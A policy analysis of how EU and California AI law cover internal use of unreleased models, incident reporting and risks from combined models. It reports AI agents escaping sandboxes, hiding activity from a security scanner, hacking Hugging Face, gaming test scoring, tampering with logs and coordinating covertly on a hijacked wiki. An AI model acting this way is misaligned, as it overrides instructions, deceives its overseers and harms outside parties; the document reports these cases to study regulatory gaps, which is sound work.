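Developers use AI partly to build more AI. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, and reported that it had improved the company's data centres, chip designs and training of the Gemini models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as reporting that AI wrote about 90 percent of internal code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Neither figure separates released models from unreleased ones, so they don't show how much Anthropic relies on models that outsiders cannot examine.

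OpenAI set goals of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it has reached the first goal by its own measurements, though people still set its research priorities.

The same model can also be riskier inside the company than outside it. Kwon and Casper note that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, trained to comply with any request. An internal model may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental software, start training runs and direct other models, none of which a customer's chatbot can normally do. Users, researchers and journalists may notice when a public model misbehaves, but only the company sees what an internal model does.

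### What the EU's duties cover before release

The EU's first model-level duty is to notify the Commission, and the two-week deadline for doing so may pass before a very large model starts training. The Code's rule on acceptable risk covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it. Pistillo points out that the Code's definition of "use" includes the signatory's own use, and that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

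The detailed Model Report is not due until the company places the model on the market. It must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, so the AI Office learns about internal use only afterwards. Until then, according to Kwon and Casper, the Office mainly has the EU Framework, which describes the company's processes in general terms, and reports of any serious incidents.

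Internal models also tend to change more often than public ones, because no customers need a stable version. A company might train a model further on its own code one week, connect it to more tools the next, and then let it start training runs. Together these changes could make the model much more dangerous. The Code requires six-monthly updates to Model Reports only for a company's most capable models on the market, with some exceptions. Other updates are required only when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. Kwon and Casper worry that a company could judge each small change immaterial and never assess their combined effect.

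### Does the AI Act cover purely internal use?

If the company plans to sell the model in the EU, its risk-management duties clearly begin before release. It is less clear whether they apply if the company plans to use the model only internally, which Pistillo calls an open question.

#### The definitions

The argument against coverage starts with the definition of "provider". A company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only by placing it on the market, and a company that only uses its model internally has not done that in the ordinary sense.

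The Act also distinguishes models from AI systems, which combine a model with other components such as an interface and tools. Under Article 2, the Act applies to companies that put a system into service, which includes supplying one "for own use" in the EU. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

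#### Recital 97

Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it. Both sides can cite Recital 97. It treats a model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model that writes code or runs experiments needs access to files, tools and computers, so most serious internal use involves such a system. Pistillo finds this the more persuasive argument for coverage. Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion, but they rely on Pistillo for it, so the two papers are not independent support.

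The recital also exempts a company's own model from the duties on models when it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that summarises staff meetings would probably qualify, but one that decides which users' posts to remove would not, because it affects their rights. Using a model for research on the company's next commercial model is harder to classify. The company will sell the result, but it could argue that the model is useful rather than essential, because its researchers managed without it before.

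The exception may not cover the largest models, because Recital 97 also provides that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations, given the harm they could do. A developer could argue that the "relevant" obligations are those that begin when a model reaches the market, or that a model used solely for research before release does not meet the definition of a general-purpose model. Both arguments are possible, but they would leave the recital's statement about systemic-risk models with little effect.

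The European Commission follows the recital's general approach. It treats a model that a company uses in-house as placed on the market if that use affects the rights of people in the EU or is essential to a product or service the company offers to others. Pistillo quotes the Commission's example without these conditions, which makes the example look broader than it is.

Pistillo also considers a simpler argument for covering internal use: the Act's definition of making a model available includes supplying it for use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, and a company's own business is a commercial activity. The EU's deforestation regulation defines the phrase this way. But Pistillo concedes that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service. The argument from recital 97 avoids that problem, but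 a recital can only clarify an article of the law, not override it.

#### Research and location

Article 2(8), one of the EU AI Act's two exclusions for research, covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reads this exclusion as ending when internal use begins. That point can be hard to identify in practice, since Anthropic's staff were already using Opus 4.6 while the company was still training it.

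Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets "scientific" by analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at products. On this reading, the exclusion would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to deceive in order to study deception, but not a model that designs better training methods for the company's next product. The analogy is limited because some scientific projects are very large and basic research may later be used in a product.

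An American developer could let only its American staff use a model and argue that the EU AI Act does not apply because the company never supplied the model for use in the EU. But Article 2 also covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, so sharing the model's research results with a Paris office might bring the system under the Act. That alone would not show that the systemic-risk duties apply to the underlying model.

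The case for coverage is therefore strongest when staff in the EU use a systemic-risk model to build commercial products, and weakest when a company trains a model purely for scientific study or uses it only outside the EU.

If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the Model Report should be due when staff start using the model for practical work, which might be months before the public release. Kwon and Casper accept the argument from recital 97 but still treat internal models as having no Model Report. It is hard to see why a model would be on the market under the Act but not under a Code meant to implement it. The Commission could resolve this in its guidelines.

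### California's summaries of internal-use risk

SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use, so there is no similar dispute about whether the law covers it. But a developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving a model to an outside laboratory mainly to test it does not count as deployment. A developer can therefore use a frontier model internally for years without publishing a transparency report on it.

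Frameworks under California's SB 53 must cover internal use, including how the developer reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively" in-house. The law does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper ask whether it depends on how long staff use the model, how much they use it, how many other systems it connects to, or how far the company relies on its output. A company could describe its use as limited if fifty researchers tried a model for a week, or if a single automated process ran it for months.

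Large developers must also send OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The word "any" means that developers must summarize each assessment they make, but the clause does not require them to make one.

A company's duty to assess its models comes from its own framework. If the company promises to assess every new model before extensive internal use, it must carry out the assessments and send OES summaries of them, but if it promises to do so "where appropriate", it might carry out none and have nothing to send. The attorney general could argue that a framework that never leads to an assessment fails to describe how the company assesses the risk, but a court would have to decide how much SB 53 requires.

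The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to OES in writing. The California Legislature did not define "reasonable" or require OES to approve the schedule. Even on the three-month schedule, if a company uses a model internally for two months and then releases it, the public may read the transparency report before OES receives the summary on internal use.

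OES must limit access to the summaries to staff who specifically need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Kwon and Casper note that the state can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They also point out that OES receives the summaries without the test data and has no independent way to check them. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies, so a developer that deliberately conceals a bad result takes a legal risk.

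Smaller frontier developers send no summaries, so the companies that depend most on internal use may be the least likely to report on it. A laboratory that keeps its models to itself has nothing to sell, so its revenue may stay below $500 million however much it spends. Firm D, the well-funded company with almost no revenue, could use its model only for internal research and would not have to send OES a summary.

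### A model cancelled after five months

Suppose a large frontier developer with staff in California and Paris has signed the Code and already sells other systemic-risk models in the EU. On 4 January 2027 it approves a plan to train a new model, Heron, with 3×10^26 FLOP, and intends to release it later that year. Staff in both offices use Heron for research and coding from 1 March. On 31 July the company cancels the model because it keeps failing to follow instructions during long tasks.

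In its California framework, the company promises to assess a model's risks before extensive internal use and again after any major increase in the model's access to tools. It carries out the first assessment in February and the second in May. It sends summaries to OES at the end of each calendar quarter.

| Document | Does it exist? | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice to the Commission** | Yes, because the company plans to release Heron | The Commission | By 18 January |
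| **EU Framework** | Yes, but it covers all the company's systemic-risk models | The AI Office | Already submitted; updates within five business days of approval |
| **Risk assessments under the Code** | Yes, if the company follows the Code | The company, unless the AI Office asks for them | During training and internal use |
| **Model Report** | Disputed | The AI Office, if internal use counts as placing on the market; otherwise nobody | By 1 March, or never |
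| **California framework** | Yes, but it covers all the company's frontier models | The public | Already published |
| **Internal-use assessments** | Yes, because the framework promises them | The company | February and May |
| **Summaries to OES** | Yes | A limited number of officials | 31 March and 30 June |
| **Transparency report** | No, because the company never deploys Heron | Nobody | Never |

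The public could read both the California framework and any summary of the EU Framework without learning that Heron existed. The Commission might add Heron to its public list of systemic-risk models, but the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, and it is unclear whether an unreleased model belongs on the list.

If the company had instead chosen to report to OES every January, officials would not have read about Heron until about five months after its cancellation. If the company had never intended to release Heron, it could also have argued that it was not the model's provider and did not have to notify the Commission. In that case the only government documents about Heron might be the two summaries in California.

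Cancelling Heron does not remove every risk, because the company may keep the model's weights. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from storing a model, and the company's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights. The company's promises to protect those weights therefore still apply to Heron.

### Two OpenAI models

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes in some detail what happened when staff began to use it.

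Earlier models usually stopped when they met a security restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one test, staff asked it to improve the training of a small language model and post the results only on the company's Slack. The benchmark's own instructions were to submit results to a public website. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted its work publicly. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and disguised what it was doing to avoid detection by a security scanner.

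OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

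The model affected people outside the company even though OpenAI had not released it. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen it and used its method. Six later record-breaking entries cited the submission.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because OpenAI had planned to sell it. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had shelved a release planned for October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirms that the company held the model back and explains in general terms that it sometimes needs more time to meet its safety standards.

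OpenAI also describes three stages that it has strengthened since its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Models start in sandboxed research, move to internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work, and may then be released externally. A model must pass a safety review before each move, and the company monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. The reviews are close to the checkpoints that Kwon and Casper find missing from the laws, but OpenAI designed them and decides whether a model passes.

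OpenAI described specific failures of the long-running model and how the company responded, but did not say when the pause happened or how many staff had access. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the public knows roughly when OpenAI changed its release plans, but not whether the model had been deployed internally and, if so, who used it, for how long, and whether they still do.

The public record also does not show how OpenAI applied either law to these models. OpenAI does not mention a regulator in its July account. It may have notified the Commission about both models and sent OES summaries of its assessments, but the summaries are confidential, so their absence from the public record does not show that OpenAI sent none. The long-running model's training compute is not public, so outsiders cannot confirm that it was a frontier model under SB 53. Getting around oversight is the only internal-use risk that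 OpenAI names when describing the scope of its framework, which makes it more likely that the company assessed that risk here, although only the company and perhaps a few officials can check.

### Earlier disclosure, trade secrets and security

Kwon and Casper point to industries that give regulators information sooner. American drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial plans and results before and during testing, and nuclear inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data. The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a drug trial exposes people to the product directly, while a coding model mostly works on the company's own computers. But internal use can still have effects outside the company, as when OpenAI's long-running model reached a public website during a test.

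Companies have good reasons to resist wide disclosure. Their training and testing details are valuable to competitors. An unreleased model may also be a company's most capable, and a document listing its abilities, permissions and security measures would help a foreign intelligence service decide what to steal. Each additional copy of that document makes a leak more likely. Heavy reporting could discourage harmless experiments if researchers had to file a form each time they tried a new model.

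These arguments are stronger against publication than against confidential reports to a regulator. The EU already expects companies to notify it of some models before release, and California has rules to protect internal-use summaries. A regulator could learn what a model can do, what it has access to and what went wrong in tests without learning how the company trained it. OpenAI's July account shows that a company can describe serious failures publicly without revealing its training methods.

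Deciding when a report should be due is harder. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could begin when a model does work the company relies on, gains access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. These conditions track risk fairly closely, but regulators would depend on companies to admit that they had met them. A threshold based on the total computing power a company uses to run a model internally would be easier to measure. But it would miss a model that did something dangerous in an afternoon, while covering one that spent months sorting harmless documents.

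A workable compromise would be for the company to send the regulator a short confidential notice before a model first gets access to the company's code or training systems, followed by test results and another notice after any major increase in the model's access. This would place little burden on developers of the few models above the laws' thresholds, but it would be useful only if the regulator had staff who could interpret the results. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list fully automated AI research among the challenges California still has to address. If models begin to improve their successors within weeks, a quarterly summary could describe a model the company has already replaced.

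## Which incidents must be reported, and by when

Incident reporting is a firm-level duty because the developer has to notice the incident, investigate it and tell the authorities, but each report concerns a particular model. The EU and California differ greatly in how much harm must occur before a developer has to report.

### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

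- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the EU AI Act, a single death counts as a serious incident, even if the AI system caused it only indirectly. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on this definition, but that guidance is for a separate reporting duty that covers high-risk AI systems. For systemic-risk models, the Commission published a reporting template in November 2025.

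The Act does not define "without undue delay" in days, but the Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) sets a deadline for each type of harm, counted from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
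| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadlines apply even if a company only suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm. A cyberattack must be reported sooner than a death, which makes sense because the attack may still be spreading while the company writes its report.

In the initial report, the company names the model and describes the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and its response. The root cause analysis can come later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, which means it has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to address the related systemic risks. A final report is due within 60 days after that. For example, a company that learned on 1 March 2027 that its model had carried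 out a serious cyberattack would have to file an initial report by 6 March and an update by 3 April. If it resolved the incident on 20 April, the final report would be due by 19 June.

The Code also requires signatories to prepare for incidents, because relevant records may be lost or overwritten before a company learns of one. Signatories must look for incidents in sources such as police reports, the media and research papers, and tell users and business customers about any direct channels for reporting them. They must keep the records for at least five years. A company that has not signed the Code is bound only by the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

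### Critical safety incidents in California

SB 53 requires all frontier developers, large or small, to report "critical safety incidents" involving their frontier models to OES. The California Legislature defines four kinds:

1. **Weights:** unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, results in death or bodily injury.
2. **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, materialises and causes harm.
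3. **Loss of control:** loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

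The OES form has to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use. The developer may amend its report if it learns more, but SB 53 requires neither an amendment nor a root cause analysis.

As with the summaries of internal-use risk, California's public records law does not cover these reports, but the state can share them with lawmakers and other government bodies. It must first consider any risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, OES must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Members of the public can report incidents too, but OES has to review only the developers' reports.

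#### Stolen weights

Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights to OES only if the theft causes death or injury. This applies even if a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of the world's most capable model, and the thief might have the model for years before anyone is hurt. Under the EU Code, a signatory would have five days to report the same theft.

The 24-hour rule does not solve this problem, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a developer learned that thieves planned to use its stolen model in an attack the following week, SB 53's incident rules would not require it to warn the authorities, because the theft would not yet have injured anyone. Other laws might require a warning, and most companies would presumably call the police anyway.

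### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks, and with fewer safeguards than its products have. The test environment was meant to be cut off from the internet, but some of the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, largely to find answers to the test.

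OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the intrusion, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

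Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security team received an alert about its own systems on 19 July, connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the event as a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation adds that the agents worked for days on ways to trick the test's scoring system into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

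The table applies each clause to these facts.

| Clause | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53:** weights | Fails | No death or bodily injury |
| **SB 53:** catastrophic harm | Fails | An autonomous cyberattack is the right kind of event, but the known damage is far too small |
| **SB 53:** loss of control | Fails | No death or bodily injury |
| **SB 53:** deception | Arguable | The agents tried to tamper with logs, but the link to catastrophic risk is uncertain |
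| **SB 53:** 24-hour rule | Fails | No known imminent danger to life |
| **AI Act:** death or serious harm to health | Fails | No known harm to anyone's health |
| **AI Act:** critical infrastructure | Fails | No known serious and irreversible disruption |
| **AI Act:** fundamental rights | Arguable | Depends on whether the private data included personal data |
| **AI Act:** property or the environment | Arguable, but weak | The intrusion is clear, but serious damage is not |
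| **Code:** serious cybersecurity breach | Applies on the facts | The agents broke into another company's servers |

#### California's deception clause

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) analysed the breach under SB 53 in July, before OpenAI and the investigators published their findings. It concluded that only the deception clause could apply and that each of the clause's elements was uncertain.

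The first requirement is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The attempts to tamper with logs make this requirement easier to meet.

The deception must also have been a way to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. This is harder to show, because the deception seems to have been aimed mainly at the scoring system, which measures performance and is not obviously a safety control. The agents escaped from the test environment by exploiting software flaws, which is not necessarily deception. The clause would fit best if OpenAI used the logs they targeted to monitor its agents.

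SB 53's exception for evaluations probably does not apply to OpenAI's test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI designed its test to see whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company.

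Finally, the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element, because an intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. OpenAI has since called the breach a "warning shot" and written that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. It found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. This finding is reassuring about the products, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also covers developing a model and using it internally, where those protections were missing.

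It is therefore arguable whether the clause applies, and the case for applying it is stronger than it was in July. It is also unclear whether either model used enough training compute to be covered, because OpenAI has not published the figures. If the clause did apply, and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August.

#### The EU's five-day deadline

The breach clearly fits the Code's description of a serious cybersecurity breach, but it is less clear that this is enough to trigger the five-day deadline. The Act's list of harms does not mention cybersecurity, and the Code provides that the Act's definitions prevail over its own. OpenAI could therefore argue that the deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the listed harms.

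On that reading, a signatory would not have to report the theft of its weights until the theft caused some other serious harm, even though the Code explicitly names such theft. This would also fit poorly with the Code's purpose, so the better reading is that signatories have agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they cause no other serious harm. A company that has not signed the Code could more easily rely on the Act's narrower list.

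The other difficulty is that OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55's duties apply to models on the market, and whether they cover internal use is unsettled. The Code's commitment covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents also took part, which provides a simpler basis for reporting if OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market. Counting from 20 July, the initial report would have been due by 25 July.

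### Which reports are on record

There is no public record of a report to OES on the Hugging Face breach. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, OES deputy director Jonathan Snow testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the investigators published their reports, so his conclusion did not take account of the published evidence that the agents had tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI could still have filed a voluntary report, which would be confidential. KQED reports that a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

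The European Commission did hear about the breach early. In *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo quotes Commission officials on 31 July as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before making them public. For OpenAI that would be no later than 21 July, well within five days. But these briefings may not have been formal reports with the contents the Code requires, and the officials had not decided whether to follow up more formally.

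The only filing the Commission has confirmed concerns a different event, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. According to TNW, a Commission spokesperson later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company reported without undue delay. Neither the Commission nor OpenAI has explained which duty the report was meant to meet. OpenAI may have filed it as a precaution, since nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable damage.

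### What developers can leave unreported

#### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories must consider near misses when they assess risks, and a report on a serious incident may include data on earlier near misses. But neither signatories nor developers in California have to report a near miss on its own.

This leaves out events like those in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach. In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. In early July heavy activity by the agents caused an outage in an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its tests, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as missed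 warnings that the models were breaking out of their test environments.

If California had required a report on such events within 15 days, OES could have received one by mid-June, nearly a month before the breach. But the managers who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A reporting duty might have failed for the same reason, unless it also gave the company a reason to pass such warnings to the right people.

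#### Serious intrusions without injury

SB 53's other three clauses depend on injury or catastrophic harm, so an intrusion that injures nobody is reportable only if it meets the deception clause or causes catastrophic damage. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents or the takeover of the German wiki.

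The public knows about these events mainly because the companies chose to disclose them or outsiders noticed. KQED pointed out in July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures, that other developers' silence did not prove their models had stayed contained. A voluntary system also puts the companies that disclose the most under the most scrutiny.

#### Harms below the thresholds

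Suppose a model gives expert help to a criminal making a chemical weapon, and the attack injures 30 people. Under SB 53, this would be hard to call a loss of control, because the model did what its user asked. It probably would not count as catastrophic harm either, because there were fewer than 50 casualties, though a prosecutor could argue that a risk of mass casualties had materialised with a lower toll than feared. An autonomous cyberattack that caused $400 million in damage without hurting anyone would be similarly hard to classify. The EU Code would require a report on the chemical attack within 15 days, or ten if somebody died, and on the cyberattack within five.

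The EU's definition also has gaps. It does not clearly cover cases where a model behaves in ways its developer never intended but does no serious harm. The German wiki may be an example.

### The argument for narrow definitions

An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". One practical reason for a limit is that AI models often misbehave in small ways. METR has found that they routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. If every attempt were reportable, a large developer might have to file thousands of reports, and officials could miss a serious one. Reporting could also take time away from containing an incident, since the same people may have to do both.

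Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also list how to sort incident information as one of California's important early decisions. Sorting matters because an office that receives more reports than it can read learns little from them.

This is a good argument against reporting every failed attempt to cheat, but a poor one against reporting stolen weights or a break-in at another company. Such events should be rare, and only a few companies train frontier models. Filling in four short answers on a form is also little work compared with investigating the event.

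Arnold and Llerena identify another weakness in the narrow definitions. The duty to report depends on whether a model was deceptive or whether an incident demonstrates greater catastrophic risk, and a developer may need a long investigation to find out. For example, the best evidence of deception in the Hugging Face breach appeared more than a month after OpenAI discovered the breach. Also, if the government receives reports only of deaths and billion-dollar losses, it will already know about most of the events reported.

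A fixed list of harms is also risky when the technology is new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that models can show unexpected capabilities after release, which can lead to types of incident nobody anticipated.

### Proposals to widen reporting

On 3 August 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal would also require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, meaning cases in which a model's conduct could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

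OpenAI's new definition of an incident matters more than the extension to unreleased models. SB 53 already covers internal use, and the Hugging Face breach fell outside the law mainly because it injured nobody. The new definition would cover that breach, and it might also cover some near misses because it refers to conduct that "could" compromise information. It would not cover the theft of a developer's own weights or an escape that stayed inside the developer's network, and it probably would not cover the German wiki case.

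Arnold and Llerena propose a broader test based on what the government would learn from a report. Companies would have to report model theft and loss of control even if no harm resulted, along with events that are unexpected, reveal advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or expose failures of safety and security. A state agency could refine the list as some kinds of incident became familiar. To limit the burden, a company dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first and a full report later, and most other incidents could have longer deadlines. The proposal would also let agencies investigate, because a form with four answers gives little information about what went wrong.

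Shorter deadlines alone would not make more incidents reportable. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, according to METR (2026). But New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so a developer in any of the three states could argue that it did not have to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

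## Risks and parties that fall between the firm and the model

Most duties in both laws apply to a single model and the company that developed it. But some risks appear only when several models work together or a model gains access to other software. Some companies hold powerful models that they did not train, and a developer can change owners or close while its models remain in use.

### Many copies of one model

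An AI agent can use other AI systems as assistants, which in the simplest case are copies of the same model. According to Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, an agent's actions are hard to predict because the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means.

The EU's Code of Practice covers copies of a model fairly well. A signatory must decide whether the "systemic risks stemming from the model" are acceptable, and Samwald and colleagues define "model" to include all versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, those with few safeguards and those in wide use, so a company cannot make a risk look small by dividing it among versions. The Code also lists the ability to run many copies in parallel as a possible source of risk.

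SB 53 is less clear because, unlike the EU's definition of systemic risk, its definition of catastrophic risk requires the harm to arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model". If 1,000 copies of a model each stole $2 million from a different company, the total would be $2 billion, twice the law's threshold. But if each theft is a separate incident, each falls far below the threshold. The statute does not define "incident". A prosecutor could argue that copies following a shared plan took part in one incident, but that would be harder if 1,000 unrelated users had each started a copy.

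### A model joined to tools

The Code's safety chapter (Samwald et al.) applies to models and not to the AI systems built on them, but it still requires companies to assess more than the bare model. The assessment should include, as far as the company can reasonably foresee, the software that others may build the model into and the computing power available when it runs. Testers must also give the model tools equivalent to those it is likely to have in use, and consider both the products the company is planning and any it knows customers have built on similar models.

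This leaves out uses that nobody could reasonably foresee, such as a customer connecting a model to unusual laboratory equipment. The company must monitor its model after release, but the Code explicitly requires it to monitor the model as part of a larger system only if the company provides or uses that system.

SB 53 excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The California Legislature did not define "materially". A model that plans an attack and uses ordinary hacking software to carry it out would almost certainly be contributing materially, but one that only translates the software's instructions might not be.

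California's reporting rule does not clearly cover new tools. A developer must publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, but it could argue that a model given a new tool is still the same model because its weights have not changed, even if it can now do much more. The EU's Code of Practice names access to additional tools as a possible reason to update a Model Report.

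### Two models that are safe only apart

Different models are harder to deal with than copies. A company might have two models, Finder and Breaker. To test whether either could carry out a serious cyberattack, it divides the attack into two stages: finding an unknown flaw in the target's software, and using it to take over the network. A model reaches the company's dangerous tier if it completes both stages in 50 percent of attempts. The company keeps a safety margin of 10 percentage points, so it acts at 40 percent.

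| | Finds a flaw | Uses the flaw | Completes both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finder alone** | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| **Breaker alone** | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| **Both together** | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The last column is the product of the other two, which assumes that success at one stage does not change the odds of success at the next. A user who assigns each model the stage it is good at has a system far above the company's limit, even though each model alone is far below that limit.

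#### Under the AI Act and the Code

If the company plans to sell the models as one product, the Code requires it to test them together, because this is the expected use. If it sells them separately, whether it must test them together depends on what it can foresee. Samwald and colleagues list collusion between models, and interactions with other AI systems, among the possible sources of risk that a signatory must consider. A company that made both models and has both sets of results would struggle to claim that the combination was unforeseeable.

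The Act's wording weakly supports this reading. Article 55, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, requires a provider to assess risks that may stem from the development, release or use of systemic-risk "models", in the plural. This could include risks that arise only from several models together, but the plural could also just be the usual way to refer to a class of models.

The Code lets a company cover several models in one Model Report, but this option only concerns how the company presents its assessment. It does not require the company to test the models in combination, so this gap remains. A company that never noticed the link between Finder and Breaker would have no reason to write a joint report.

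The order of release also matters. If Finder came out in March and Breaker in June, Finder's report could have been accurate when the company wrote it. Breaker's release would make it inaccurate, even though Finder hadn't changed. The company would have to update Finder's report, but not necessarily before releasing Breaker, because the Code sets that deadline only for deliberate changes to the model the report covers. The company's best chance to catch the problem is therefore when it assesses Breaker.

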